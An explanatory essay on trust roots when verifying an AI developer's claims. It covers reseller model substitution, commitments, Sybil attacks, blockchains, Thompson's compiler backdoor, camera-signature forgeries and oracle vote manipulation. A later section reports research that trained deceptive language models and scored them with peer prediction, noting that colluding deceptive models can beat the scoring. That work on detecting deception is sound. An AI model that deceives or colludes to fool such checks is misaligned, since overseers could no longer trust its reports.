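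Many people reach AI models through unofficial resellers. An audit cited in *AEX* (Guan, 2026) found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers, and nearly 46% of the endpoints the audit evaluated failed a test of which model was answering. AEX adds a signature to each reply that ties it to the customer's request, so she can tell if anyone changed either on the way. Guan says that if the signer is malicious, or the customer trusts the wrong signer, the signature proves only that this signer produced it. A reseller that secretly serves a cheaper model can sign every reply with its own key, and every check will pass if the customer trusts that key.

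### Commitments without a third party

Tracing finds the roots of an existing scheme, but it doesn't show whether a better design could do without them, which depends on the task.

Two people can make an ordinary commitment without any help. *Efficient Commitment Schemes with Bounded Sender and Unbounded Receiver* describes a scheme by the cryptographer Moni Naor that takes two rounds of messages. It needs only a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The developer can commit to a single bit, 0 or 1, as follows:

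1. The customer sends a random string *R* of 3*n* bits.
2. The developer picks a random seed of *n* bits and stretches it to 3*n* bits. To commit to 0, it sends the result. To commit to 1, it first flips every bit of the result where *R* has a 1.
3. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the bit and the seed, and the customer repeats the calculation.

To cheat, the developer would need two seeds whose stretched strings differ in precisely the places where *R* has a 1. There are 2²ⁿ pairs of seeds and 2³ⁿ possible values of *R*, so the chance that any pair works for a random *R* is at most 1 in 2ⁿ. The customer supplies *R* herself and needn't trust anyone else to choose it. (She could choose the *h* of a Pedersen commitment for the same reason.)

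### Commitments that work alongside others

A commitment that is secure on its own can still fail when people use several at once. Suppose two companies make sealed bids in an auction, using the small Pedersen numbers from before. The first bids 3 with *r* = 5 and publishes 6. The second can outbid it by one without knowing the bid or breaking the commitment. It multiplies 6 by 4 to get 24, which leaves 1 when divided by 23, and publishes 1 as its own commitment. When the first company reveals 3 and 5, the second reveals 4 and 5. The check passes because 4⁴ leaves 3, 9⁵ leaves 8, and 3 × 8 = 24 leaves 1.

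Cryptographers can stop this trick when all the bidders use the same suitably designed protocol. But a cheater might copy a commitment into a different protocol, and nobody can list in advance every protocol that will run on the internet. In *Universally Composable Commitments* (2001), Canetti and Fischlin sought a commitment that stays secure alongside arbitrary other protocols. They proved that two parties can't create one without some setup, even if each knows which messages come from the other.

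Their definition of security compares the real protocol with an ideal version in which an honest messenger carries the envelope. The committer tells the messenger the value, the messenger tells the receiver only that a value has been chosen, and later the messenger opens the envelope on request. The real protocol is secure if every attack on it has an equivalent in the ideal version, where the messenger keeps it from doing harm. A program called a simulator translates each attack so that an outside observer, who stands for everything else on the network, cannot tell which version he is watching.

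The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose some two-party protocol meets this definition with no setup. The observer secretly tosses a coin and writes the committer's messages himself, following the honest instructions for committing to the result. A corrupt committer just passes them on.
2. In the ideal version, the simulator receives these messages and has to give the messenger a value immediately. If it gives the wrong one, the messenger will later reveal a value that doesn't match the coin, and the observer will notice. The simulator must therefore be able to work out the coin toss from the commitment.
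3. The simulator is an ordinary program. It has no secret key and can't rewind the observer to try again. A dishonest receiver can therefore run the same program on an honest committer's messages and learn the value before the committer opens it.
4. The commitment therefore doesn't hide its value, which contradicts the assumption that it was secure.

Setup avoids the third step. Suppose both parties start with the same public string, which somebody generated at random. In the proof, the simulator makes the string itself and keeps a secret that unlocks commitments. A real receiver has the string but not the secret, so he can't copy what the simulator does.

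However, whoever generates the string in practice could also keep the secret. In his 2007 survey *Treading the Impossible*, Canetti warns that a subverted string-maker could completely undermine a protocol's security without anyone detecting it. He describes several alternatives. Each party can register a key with a server it chooses and trusts to keep that key secret, while trusting the other parties' servers only to issue properly formed keys. The two parties can also use a group of helper computers, most of which must be honest. These arrangements spread the trust, but they all require something the two parties can't provide themselves.

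The theorem applies to one demanding definition of security. *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions* constructs commitments with no trusted setup that remain secure even if an attacker can have other commitments of his choice opened. It uses a different definition, so it doesn't refute Canetti and Fischlin. Their theorem also doesn't prevent the developer from sending the customer one commitment to its incident count. The theorem matters more to people who build auctions or payment systems where many protocols run at once.

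### One company with many names

Canetti and Fischlin also assume that each party has a unique identity. On an open network, that is a lot to assume.

Suppose the developer tells the customer that ten independent witnesses sign its log's fingerprint every night. She checks the signatures, and all ten are valid. But anyone can create ten keys in a second, so the developer could be all ten witnesses.

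*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines when a participant can rule out one party posing as several without an authority that vouches for identities. In its model, participants know each other only through messages, and every message reaches everyone, which the internet doesn't guarantee. The only direct way to show that two names belong to two parties is to make them do something that one party couldn't do alone. For example, the participant can send each name a different random number and ask for text that, when combined with the number, produces a hash ending in many zeros. Finding the text takes a lot of computing, while checking it takes one hash.

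Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

- *Unequal resources.* A party with 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as at least 500 participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
- *Tests at different times.* If the customer doesn't test everyone at once, one party can pass under one name, then another, and so on without limit.
- *Vouching.* If she accepts anyone whom three accepted names vouch for, a cheater who gets three names accepted can add as many more as it likes.
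- *Uncoordinated testers.* Suppose 100 honest participants run tests at different times, and a newcomer needs five of them to vouch for it. A cheater with one weak computer can split them into 20 groups of five and take the tests under a different name for each group, so it ends up with 20 accepted names.

To prevent this without an authority, all participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same moment, and each identity would need more participants to vouch for it than there are cheaters. Douceur judges, but does not prove, that these conditions are unrealistic for a large system, and it is hard to imagine the public internet meeting them.

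The authority may be hard to see, as when a system tells computers apart by their internet addresses and so relies on the organisations that hand out the addresses. The customer can avoid relying on such an authority by choosing the witnesses herself from people she already knows to be separate. She then relies on how she came to know them, which she cannot check with signatures.

### What Bitcoin uses instead of an authority

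Bitcoin has run since 2009 without anybody certifying its participants, because its design does not require counting them.

Computers called miners gather transactions into blocks. Each block includes the hash of the previous block and is valid only if its own hash is small enough, so a miner has to make a huge number of attempts to produce one. This is called proof of work, and it resembles Douceur's puzzle. If two versions of the ledger compete, users' software accepts the one that took more work.

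A miner with 10% of the computing power finds about 10% of the blocks, whether it uses one name or a thousand. False names therefore don't increase its influence, and gaining more influence requires more electricity and equipment.

Suppose an attacker with a share *q* of the computing power wants to replace some recent blocks with a version of its own. Let *a* be the chance that it ever gains one block on everyone else. The attacker finds the next block with probability *q* and has then succeeded. Otherwise it falls one further behind and has to gain two blocks, which has probability *a*². So

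*a* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*².

The solutions are *a* = 1 and *a* = *q*/(1 − *q*), and the second applies when *q* is less than half. An attacker that starts six blocks behind has to gain a block six times, so its chance of catching up is *a*⁶. With 10% of the power, this is (1/9)⁶, or about 1 in 530,000. With 30%, it is about 0.6%. With half or more, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually.

Bitcoin's security depends on the assumption that no group acting together controls most of the computing power. The protocol can't check this. Many miners combine their machines in pools, so the number of people who would have to collude may be much smaller than the number of miners.

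Ethereum has used proof of stake instead since 2022. Participants deposit coins and vote in proportion to their deposits, and a participant that signs conflicting votes loses some of its coins. A block becomes final when participants with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. If two conflicting blocks both became final, participants with at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of the deposits would have voted for both, which breaks the rules, and they could lose coins.

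But people who have withdrawn their deposits no longer risk losing them, so they could use their old keys to sign an alternative history. A computer that had been offline for months might be unable to tell which history was real. Its owner needs a recent checkpoint from a friend, a website or the software's publisher, and that source becomes a trust root.

Both systems can establish the order of entries in the ledger and whether each entry followed its rules, which is enough to stop someone spending the same coin twice. If the developer posts its nightly fingerprint on Bitcoin, the customer can date it to within a few hours without relying on a time service. The authority thesis is therefore false for this kind of statement too, if the assumption about the majority holds.

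Miners can't see what happened on the developer's servers, and token holders asked to vote on it couldn't see it either.

### Thompson's compiler

The customer uses software to read the ledger, check signatures and verify proofs, so she also has to trust that software. She could read its source code line by line, but a compiler has to translate the source into machine instructions before the program can run.

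Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explains how a compiler can defeat this precaution:

1. Thompson adds some lines to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler translates Unix's login program, these lines insert a secret password that lets him into any account. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see them.
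2. He adds more lines that recognise the compiler's own source. Whenever the compiler translates itself, these insert both sets of lines into the result.
3. He compiles this version, installs it, and deletes all the added lines from the source.

The source of both programs is now clean. But a suspicious user who recompiles the compiler from that source has to use the installed compiler, which puts the hidden lines back. A compiler like this could also make the customer's checking program accept every signature, and the customer would find nothing wrong with the source.

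Thompson concludes that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself. He adds that tampering is harder to detect in lower-level code, such as a processor's microcode.

Thompson also tried the attack at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, says that nobody detected it. But according to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes that relies on forum comments, a colleague in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

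### A second compiler

Wheeler's paper, which first appeared in 2005, describes a way to detect Thompson's attack. It develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The test needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler that is as unrelated to it as possible:

1. Compile the suspect's source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler. Its machine code will look different from the suspect's, but if the suspect is clean the two should behave in the same way.
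2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect really came from that source, the two files should be identical, because two programs with the same behaviour have translated the same text. If the suspect contains hidden lines, the files will differ. The suspect compiler can't interfere, because nobody runs it during these three steps. (The tester does have to confirm beforehand that the suspect can reproduce itself. A compiler that writes the current time into its output, for instance, would fail the comparison for an innocent reason.)

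The second compiler can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't tamper with this source in the same way. Wheeler suggests using a compiler that is older than the suspect, since its makers are unlikely to have planned an attack on a program that didn't exist yet. He prefers original disks to a fresh download, which someone could have altered.

Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a formal proof of the method and demonstrates it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small compiler that had been corrupted on purpose.

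So Thompson's conclusion is too strong. The customer doesn't have to write everything herself, but she does have to assume that the two compilers don't share a hidden change. If attackers had subverted one compiler in 100 at random, the chance that both of hers were bad would be 1 in 10,000, and even then the attack would fail unless the second compiler could recognise the first. That figure depends on the two being independent. If somebody originally built the second compiler with the first, one infection could have reached both.

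The test is also limited to showing that the program matches its source. If the source contains a back door, the program will too, but reviewers can find it by reading the source.

Few users will run this test. Wheeler suggests that organisations could run it and publish the hashes of the compilers that pass. Most people would rely on these organisations as authorities, but anyone who doubted them and had the source could repeat the test.

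### Making the root smaller

In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), Nick Szabo, who had helped build a certificate authority, argues that designers should care more about whom a system relies on than about how elegant its cryptography is. He complains that they add a "trusted third party" to a protocol as if it cost nothing, and leave somebody else to make it trustworthy. At the time, a certificate could cost several hundred dollars, while the security software that used it cost a few dollars.

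Szabo supports a suggestion by Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". For the five-step certificate, the statement becomes "The verifier is vulnerable to the chip maker, the publisher of the system image and the model vendor". This is more informative than saying any third party can verify the certificate, though both are true.

He concedes that "all security protocols have security holes", but he wants designers to replace complicated institutions with simpler ones and some mathematics. Remote attestation is one of his examples. It lets users check which code a server runs, though they still have to trust the maker of the security hardware. That maker is separate from the company that runs the server, which is an improvement if the two companies have no reason to collude.

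Spreading trust over several parties can make a system less reliable. One of Szabo's examples is a chain of relays that pass on a message so that nobody can trace the sender. The sender stays anonymous if any one relay is honest, but the message arrives only if all of them work. Suppose there are three relays, and each independently has a 90% chance of being honest and a 90% chance of working. The chance that all three are dishonest is 0.1%, but the message gets through only about 73% of the time.

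Szabo's argument about prices is dated because Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015. The vulnerability remains, because a browser accepts certificates from a long list of authorities, and most users have never heard of most of them. Szabo also accepts that some third parties are worth having, such as Visa and the product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories, which let strangers do business with each other.

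Szabo would sometimes rather accept a small security gap than pay an institution to close it. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, can remember the key it sees on the first connection and warn the user if the key later changes. An attacker who interferes with the first connection can defeat this check, but Szabo knew of no case where this had compromised an SSH user's privacy. The customer could do the same with the developer's key, saving it the first time they deal with each other. If she is worried about that first time, she can phone someone she knows at the company and ask them to read out the key's fingerprint.

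## Facts from outside: devices, votes and payments for agreement

A customer who has confirmed the developer's key still doesn't know whether the developer's reports are accurate, and a program can't check them against the outside world for her. For example, a program on a blockchain might insure airline passengers and pay out 200 if a flight lands more than two hours late. Every computer that maintains the ledger runs the program, and all of them must get the same result. If each one looked up the arrival time on the web, two computers that checked five minutes apart could get different answers and disagree about who owns the 200. A computer that joined a year later and replayed the ledger might not find the arrival time. The program therefore reads only what is already on the ledger, and somebody has to put the arrival time there.

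Blockchain developers call a service that does this an oracle. If the oracle records the wrong time, every computer will agree on the wrong payment.

### What an oracle can prove

Oracles have become good at proving where a report came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two fields use each other's tools, describes a common design in which a committee of computers fetches the same data separately and a program combines the answers. This works as long as the dishonest fraction of the committee stays below a limit, such as a third. If ten computers report a flight's arrival time and the program takes the median, three dishonest ones can't push it outside the range of the honest answers. But if the airline's website shows the wrong time, all the honest computers will report that time.

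Oracles can also handle data that isn't public. Suppose the developer can log in to its network carrier's website and see where its traffic went in September. It could send the customer a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to forge. A saved copy of the encrypted page is no better, because the website and its visitor share the key that protects the connection, so the visitor could have written the page. A protocol named DECO solves this problem:

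1. The developer and the oracle set up the connection to the carrier together. Each holds only part of the key, so the developer can't forge a page.
2. The developer fetches the page and commits to the encrypted version.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that the page has a certain property, such as listing no transfers to unknown addresses.

Other versions use attested hardware or have the oracle relay the connection. Relaying needs fewer resources, but an attacker who can reroute internet traffic may defeat it.

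Allen and colleagues say that an oracle can ensure only that data came from a particular source, not that it is correct. They add that a trustworthy source is often a strong sign of trustworthy data. That seems right for a carrier with no stake in the developer's reputation, but the customer still has to trust the carrier's report. To avoid this reliance, designers have tried devices, votes, and payments to people whose reports match.

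### What a camera's signature covers

Suppose the developer sends the customer a photograph of its monitoring screen, which reads "Incidents in September: 0". The camera has signed the photograph, and her software confirms that nobody has edited it.

Several camera makers offer such signatures under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). In outline, it works like this:

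1. The photographer loads a digital certificate onto the camera. Nikon's users import theirs from the company's cloud service.
2. When she takes a picture, the camera writes a list of statements about it, such as which camera took it, when, and who the photographer was. The standard calls these assertions.
3. The camera adds a hash of the picture to the list and signs the result with its secret key.
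4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and traces the certificate back to an issuer it accepts.

C2PA's implementation guidance defines an assertion simply as a statement that somebody makes about a file. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, validation should establish that the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are "free from tampering". It should not judge whether the information is good or bad.

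A camera records the light that reaches its sensor. If the developer types a 0 into a text file and photographs it on the screen, the signature will be valid and the photograph will be genuine. The same is true of a photograph of a staged car crash or a printed forgery. A camera that also measured distance might detect a flat screen, but it couldn't detect that the crash was staged.

The signature does make some frauds harder. The developer can no longer alter the number in an editing program or change the date on an old photograph, and instead has to stage a false scene in front of the camera. Staging a flooded street would be very difficult, but putting a false number on a screen takes a few seconds.

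Other sensors have the same weakness. A thermometer that signs its readings in a vaccine shipment measures the air around it, so a driver whose refrigerator has failed can put the thermometer in a bucket of ice. Somebody has to control where the device is, and it shouldn't be the person whose claim it checks.

### The pug in the cockpit

The camera itself can also go wrong. On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released firmware for its Z6III camera with an "Authenticity Service" based on the C2PA standard. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a way around it using the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. He took a picture with a second Z6III that had no certificate, and the certified camera used it in a multiple exposure and signed the result. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, this first test image was a photo of a screenshot.

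Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September. The next day it announced that it had suspended the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports. Horshack then used an AI model to make a picture of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format, and got the certified camera to sign an exact digital copy. An online checking tool accepted the signature.

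Later that month Nikon emailed its users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email's statement that the credentials on the affected images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers who had used the camera during those weeks lost their credentials too.

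The camera's software signed something it shouldn't have, so Horshack didn't need to break the signature or steal a key. Similarly, a security chip will sign whatever record a program gives it.

Withdrawing the certificates didn't stop the forgeries from passing either. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that a camera with a certificate would keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The available checking tools also didn't check by default whether a certificate was still valid. When Horshack turned that check on, his forgeries failed, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to make it the default. Someone who receives a signed photograph needs to know whether her software checks for withdrawn certificates, because without that check a green tick may only mean that the certificate was once valid.

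Camera makers have continued with the standard. Canon (2026) announced in May that it would roll out a system to issue certificates and add trusted timestamps for news organisations. If a key leaks, timestamps can show which photographs the camera signed before the leak. They would have helped Nikon's users little, because their cameras had the flaw from the day the service began.

### Putting the facts to a vote

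Polymarket is a website where people bet on events by trading contracts on a blockchain. When an event is over, a program pays the winners, so it needs to know what happened. For this Polymarket has relied on an oracle named UMA, which holds a vote if people disagree. CoinDesk (2025) and Fortune (2024) describe the procedure:

1. Anyone can propose a result by putting up a bond of $750.
2. For two hours, anyone else can challenge it by putting up a bond too.
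3. If nobody does, the proposed result stands.
4. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote, and each has as many votes as tokens.

Weighting votes by tokens makes false names useless, as proof of stake does, but it also means that votes are for sale.

In March 2025 about $7 million was bet on the question "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" The two countries had not agreed a deal, but between 24 and 25 March the market's estimated probability rose from 9% to 100%, and the contract paid out as "yes" after a vote. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports that one participant had used 25% of the voting power.

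Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* quotes Polymarket's admission that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users". Polymarket refused to refund those who lost money, and it called the episode "unprecedented", according to a headline carried by CoinGlass' *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution*. Many users accused the large UMA holder of manipulation. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

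The ledger correctly recorded the votes and paid the winners according to the result. It would have done the same if the deal had been real. A customer who audited every line of code would have found nothing wrong with the payment.

### Why the other voters might go along

If the 25% refers to votes cast, the large holder needed more than a third of the remaining votes for a majority. Some of the other "yes" voters may have thought that answer was right, but UMA's rules also give voters a reason to follow a large holder.

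Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, explains that UMA fines people who vote with the minority. UMA says this pushes voters toward the correct outcome, and it will if each voter expects the others to be honest. But suppose the fine is 10, and a voter knows there is no deal but thinks "yes" has a 60% chance of winning. She expects to lose 6 if she votes "no" and only 4 if she votes "yes". The rule rewards her for predicting the result, which depends heavily on how a holder with a quarter of the tokens votes.

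A voter may also have money on the bet. The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. Over a year, at least one voter had a financial stake in more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

Polymarket replies that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. This is a fair point, because most bets concern things that anyone can look up, such as who won an election. Someone who proposes a false result will probably lose the bond, so the threat of a vote is usually enough to deter false proposals. But it deters them only when voters can find out what happened.

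Many disputes are about what a question means rather than what happened. In one from 2026, the question was whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. It sold 32 coins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Everyone could agree on those dates and still disagree about whether a sale counts if nobody can confirm it before the deadline. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a larger dispute over whether an interim agreement satisfied a contract that required "permanent" peace. More observation won't close these specification gaps. Someone has to interpret the terms, preferably someone with no money on the answer.

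Polymarket's founder called the process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that alleges the process is open to manipulation. The company has since designed a new version of its system, described in The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). The new version can take results from UMA, a rival oracle named Chainlink or other data sources, and Polymarket tentatively planned to use it for new markets from 2 November. This would let the company pick a better reporter for each kind of question, but it would still have to rely on a reporter.

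### Paying reviewers to agree

UMA's fine is a crude version of an idea that economists have studied for two decades. They ask whether a customer who can't check any reports can pay for them in a way that makes honesty the reporters' best strategy. If so, she might get reliable reports without an authority.

Suppose she hires two reviewers, who separately read the agent's actions and judge whether the developer's description of each action is true. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. She can't tell when they are right, so she pays them whenever they agree.

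If both are honest, they are both right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. If both always say "true" without reading anything, they agree 100% of the time, so her payments reward them for doing no work.

When most descriptions are true, payment for agreement can discourage even a reviewer who wants to be honest from reporting a false one. Suppose 95% are true and a reviewer judges one to be false. Because false descriptions are rare, there is still an 83% chance that she is mistaken. There is therefore about a 70% chance that the other reviewer will say "true", so she can expect to earn more by saying "true" as well. As *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) notes, payment for agreement can make people suppress what they know when they expect to be in the minority, and here they would suppress the information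 the customer most needs.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a solution in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which they named peer prediction. The payer turns each report into a forecast of what the other reviewer will say, and pays according to how accurate the forecast is. In this example, a report of "false" becomes a forecast that there is a 70% chance the other reviewer will say "true", and a report of "true" becomes a forecast of 79%.

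One suitable payment is 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. Under this rule, a forecaster earns the most on average by giving the probability she believes. A reviewer who has judged a description false believes the 70% figure, so she earns about 0.788 on average for an honest "false" and 0.779 for a dishonest "true". The difference is small, but the customer can multiply all the payments by 100.

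This makes honesty the best choice for each reviewer if the other is honest, but it doesn't stop them from colluding. If both always say "true", the forecast is 79% every time and each earns about 0.957, while honest reviewers average about 0.825. The customer also has to know the 95% and the 80% to calculate the forecasts.

### Surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec removed that last requirement in 2004, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. His method needs many reviewers. Each gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Reviewers earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and they are also paid for accurate predictions.

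The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. With the earlier numbers, an honest reviewer who judges the description false predicts that 30% of the others will say "false", and one who judges it true predicts 21%.

If the description is false, 80% of the reviewers will say so, while the group predicted that only about 28% would. The score for "false" is then ln(0.80 / 0.28), or about 1.04. The table shows all four cases from the point of view of a reviewer who has judged the description false and expects the others to be honest.

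| Her answer | Score if the description is false (17% chance) | Score if it is true (83% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | +1.04 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| "True" | −1.27 | +0.04 | −0.19 |

A participant who is probably in the minority can still expect to earn more by answering honestly, because she gets a large bonus in the unlikely case that she is not. If everyone always says "true" and predicts that everyone else will too, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero.

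This result is the best argument that unchecked reports can be worth something. Nobody looks up the truth at any stage, and the payer doesn't need to know how accurate the reviewers are. But the reviewers must all start from the same beliefs about how often descriptions are true and how often people misjudge them. In practice, a cynical reviewer and a trusting one will make different predictions from the same evidence, and honest reports may then no longer be expected to earn the most.

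### Many tasks at once

If two reviewers judge many descriptions, the customer can use a simpler method. She measures how often they agree about the same description, then subtracts how often one reviewer's answer on one description matches the other's answer on a different one. The second rate is the agreement she should expect from habit alone.

The table assumes that half of the descriptions are true.

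| What the two reviewers do | Agreement on the same description | Agreement on different descriptions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, with independent errors | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "true" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Each toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copy the same AI model, which is right 80% of the time | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Say "true" if the description has an even number of words | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

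Reviewers no longer earn a reward for always saying "true". This improves on paying for agreement, and it works even if the customer knows nothing about the reviewers' accuracy.

However, reviewers earn little for honesty when one answer is rare. If 95% of the descriptions are true, honest reviewers agree 68% of the time on the same description and about 65% on different ones, so the score falls from 0.18 to 0.03. If 99% are true, it falls below 0.01. Incidents are rare, so the customer would have to offer large payments to make careful reading worthwhile.

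This method rests on a more general theory. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) builds on a 2019 theorem by Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck, who showed that honesty is the best strategy if each reviewer's pay equals the mutual information between the reports. Mutual information measures how much one report reduces uncertainty about another. Once a reviewer has formed a judgement, distorting it can't increase the mutual information, since distortion can only lose information. The payer can't observe the mutual information directly and must estimate it from a limited number of reports. The paper examines when this is possible.

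Reviewers may also be unable to give detailed judgements, or unwilling to reveal all they know. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* proposes asking them only for rankings and paying them according to how many pairs they put in the same order. If one reviewer ranks three incidents A, B, C by seriousness and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree about two of the three pairs. The method's strong guarantees hold only if the reviewers' information satisfies certain conditions.

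### Errors that reviewers share

The last two rows of the table are the most worrying. Two reviewers who copy the same AI model earn nearly three times as much as two who read carefully, even though the copied answers are no more accurate. Two reviewers who count words earn just as much, though their answers contain no information about the developer.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that a reviewer can't gain by distorting the judgement she has already formed. A reviewer who counts words has replaced her judgement with something easier to agree about.

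Reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer without conspiring. Two honest reviewers who trained at the same firm may have learned the same mistaken rule, for example that emails to a supplier never count as incidents. Their shared mistake will raise their score, because the customer's formula counts it the same as shared knowledge.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) offers a partial remedy for payers who suspect that workers are using a language model to do their work. The payer also has a model label every item, then counts only the agreement between workers that the model's labels don't explain.

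In the example, the customer could group the descriptions by whether her model labels them "true" or "false", and compare different descriptions only within a group. Reviewers who copy that model always agree within a group, both on the same description and on different ones, so their score drops from 0.50 to 0. Honest reviewers whose errors are independent of the model's still score about 0.12, because they catch some of its mistakes. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this kind of cheating can only reduce the score, apart from a small error.

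But the reviewers who count words still score 0.50, because the labels from the customer's model are unrelated to word count. She can remove the reward for copying a source only if she thinks of that source or one that behaves very much like it.

### Peer prediction on language models

Language models are natural candidates for this approach because people increasingly can't check the models' output. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train models.

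Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and usually smaller model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is. It then reads a second participant's answer and makes a new estimate. The second participant's score is

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

The score is ln 3, or about 1.1, if the expert's estimate rises from 10% to 30%, and about −0.7 if it falls from 10% to 5%. The participants take turns in both roles. The idea is that an honest and informative answer should help someone predict what others will write, including their mistakes.

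For the training experiment, the researchers collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and kept the correct answers out of the scoring. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less truthful. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly worked less well.

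In the evaluation, a model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies heavily on what it reads. A misleading answer then does more damage to its predictions and earns a lower score.

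The results are uneven, though. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model answered each question. A reliable method should score the honest copy higher nearly every time, while chance would give 50%. The method scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, 77% with 1.5 billion, 44% with 3 billion, and 74% with 7 billion. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

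In one comparison, direct judging was also better at predicting which individual answers were correct. A judge with 7 billion parameters achieved a correlation of 0.24, and the best peer-prediction expert achieved 0.19. The case for peer prediction is therefore strongest when the participants are much more capable than any available judge.

### What the guarantee assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by lying if the others are honest, and that no other equilibrium in their model pays more. The proof assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, which Qiu and colleagues call unrealistic. Their second theorem instead assumes a large pool of participants and experts whose beliefs are representative of the same population, and shows that honesty is then approximately the best strategy.

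Both theorems count a participant as dishonest only if it changes its private answer by some rule before reporting it. This leaves out participants that coordinate, like the reviewers who count words. The paper says that collusion needs further research, and its tests show why. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert resisted deception better, although its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

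"Honest" in these theorems also means reporting what one believes. If every participant learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, their honest answers will repeat it and still score well, because each answer helps the expert predict the others. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), which proposes a related method that works without access to a model's probabilities, points out that AI evaluators can be biased, especially when they share an architecture or training data with the models they evaluate. A customer who uses five models from the same company as reviewers may therefore not get five independent reviews.

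She can test for this if she can check a few answers herself. Suppose she investigates 20 of the descriptions thoroughly and keeps a reviewer only if he was right about at least 14. An honest reviewer who is right 80% of the time has about a 91% chance of passing. One who counts words is right half the time and has about a 6% chance. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert in a similar way, by trying several models on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. The customer can then use peer prediction on the thousands of descriptions she has no time to check, but she has to get the first 20 answers some other way.

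## AI systems said to verify themselves

The developer offers to spare the customer from investigating those 20 descriptions. Its agent already reviews all its own work, and last month judged 99% of its descriptions to be true. The developer says that this makes the system self-verifying, and that no outsider could know the agent's work as well as the agent does.

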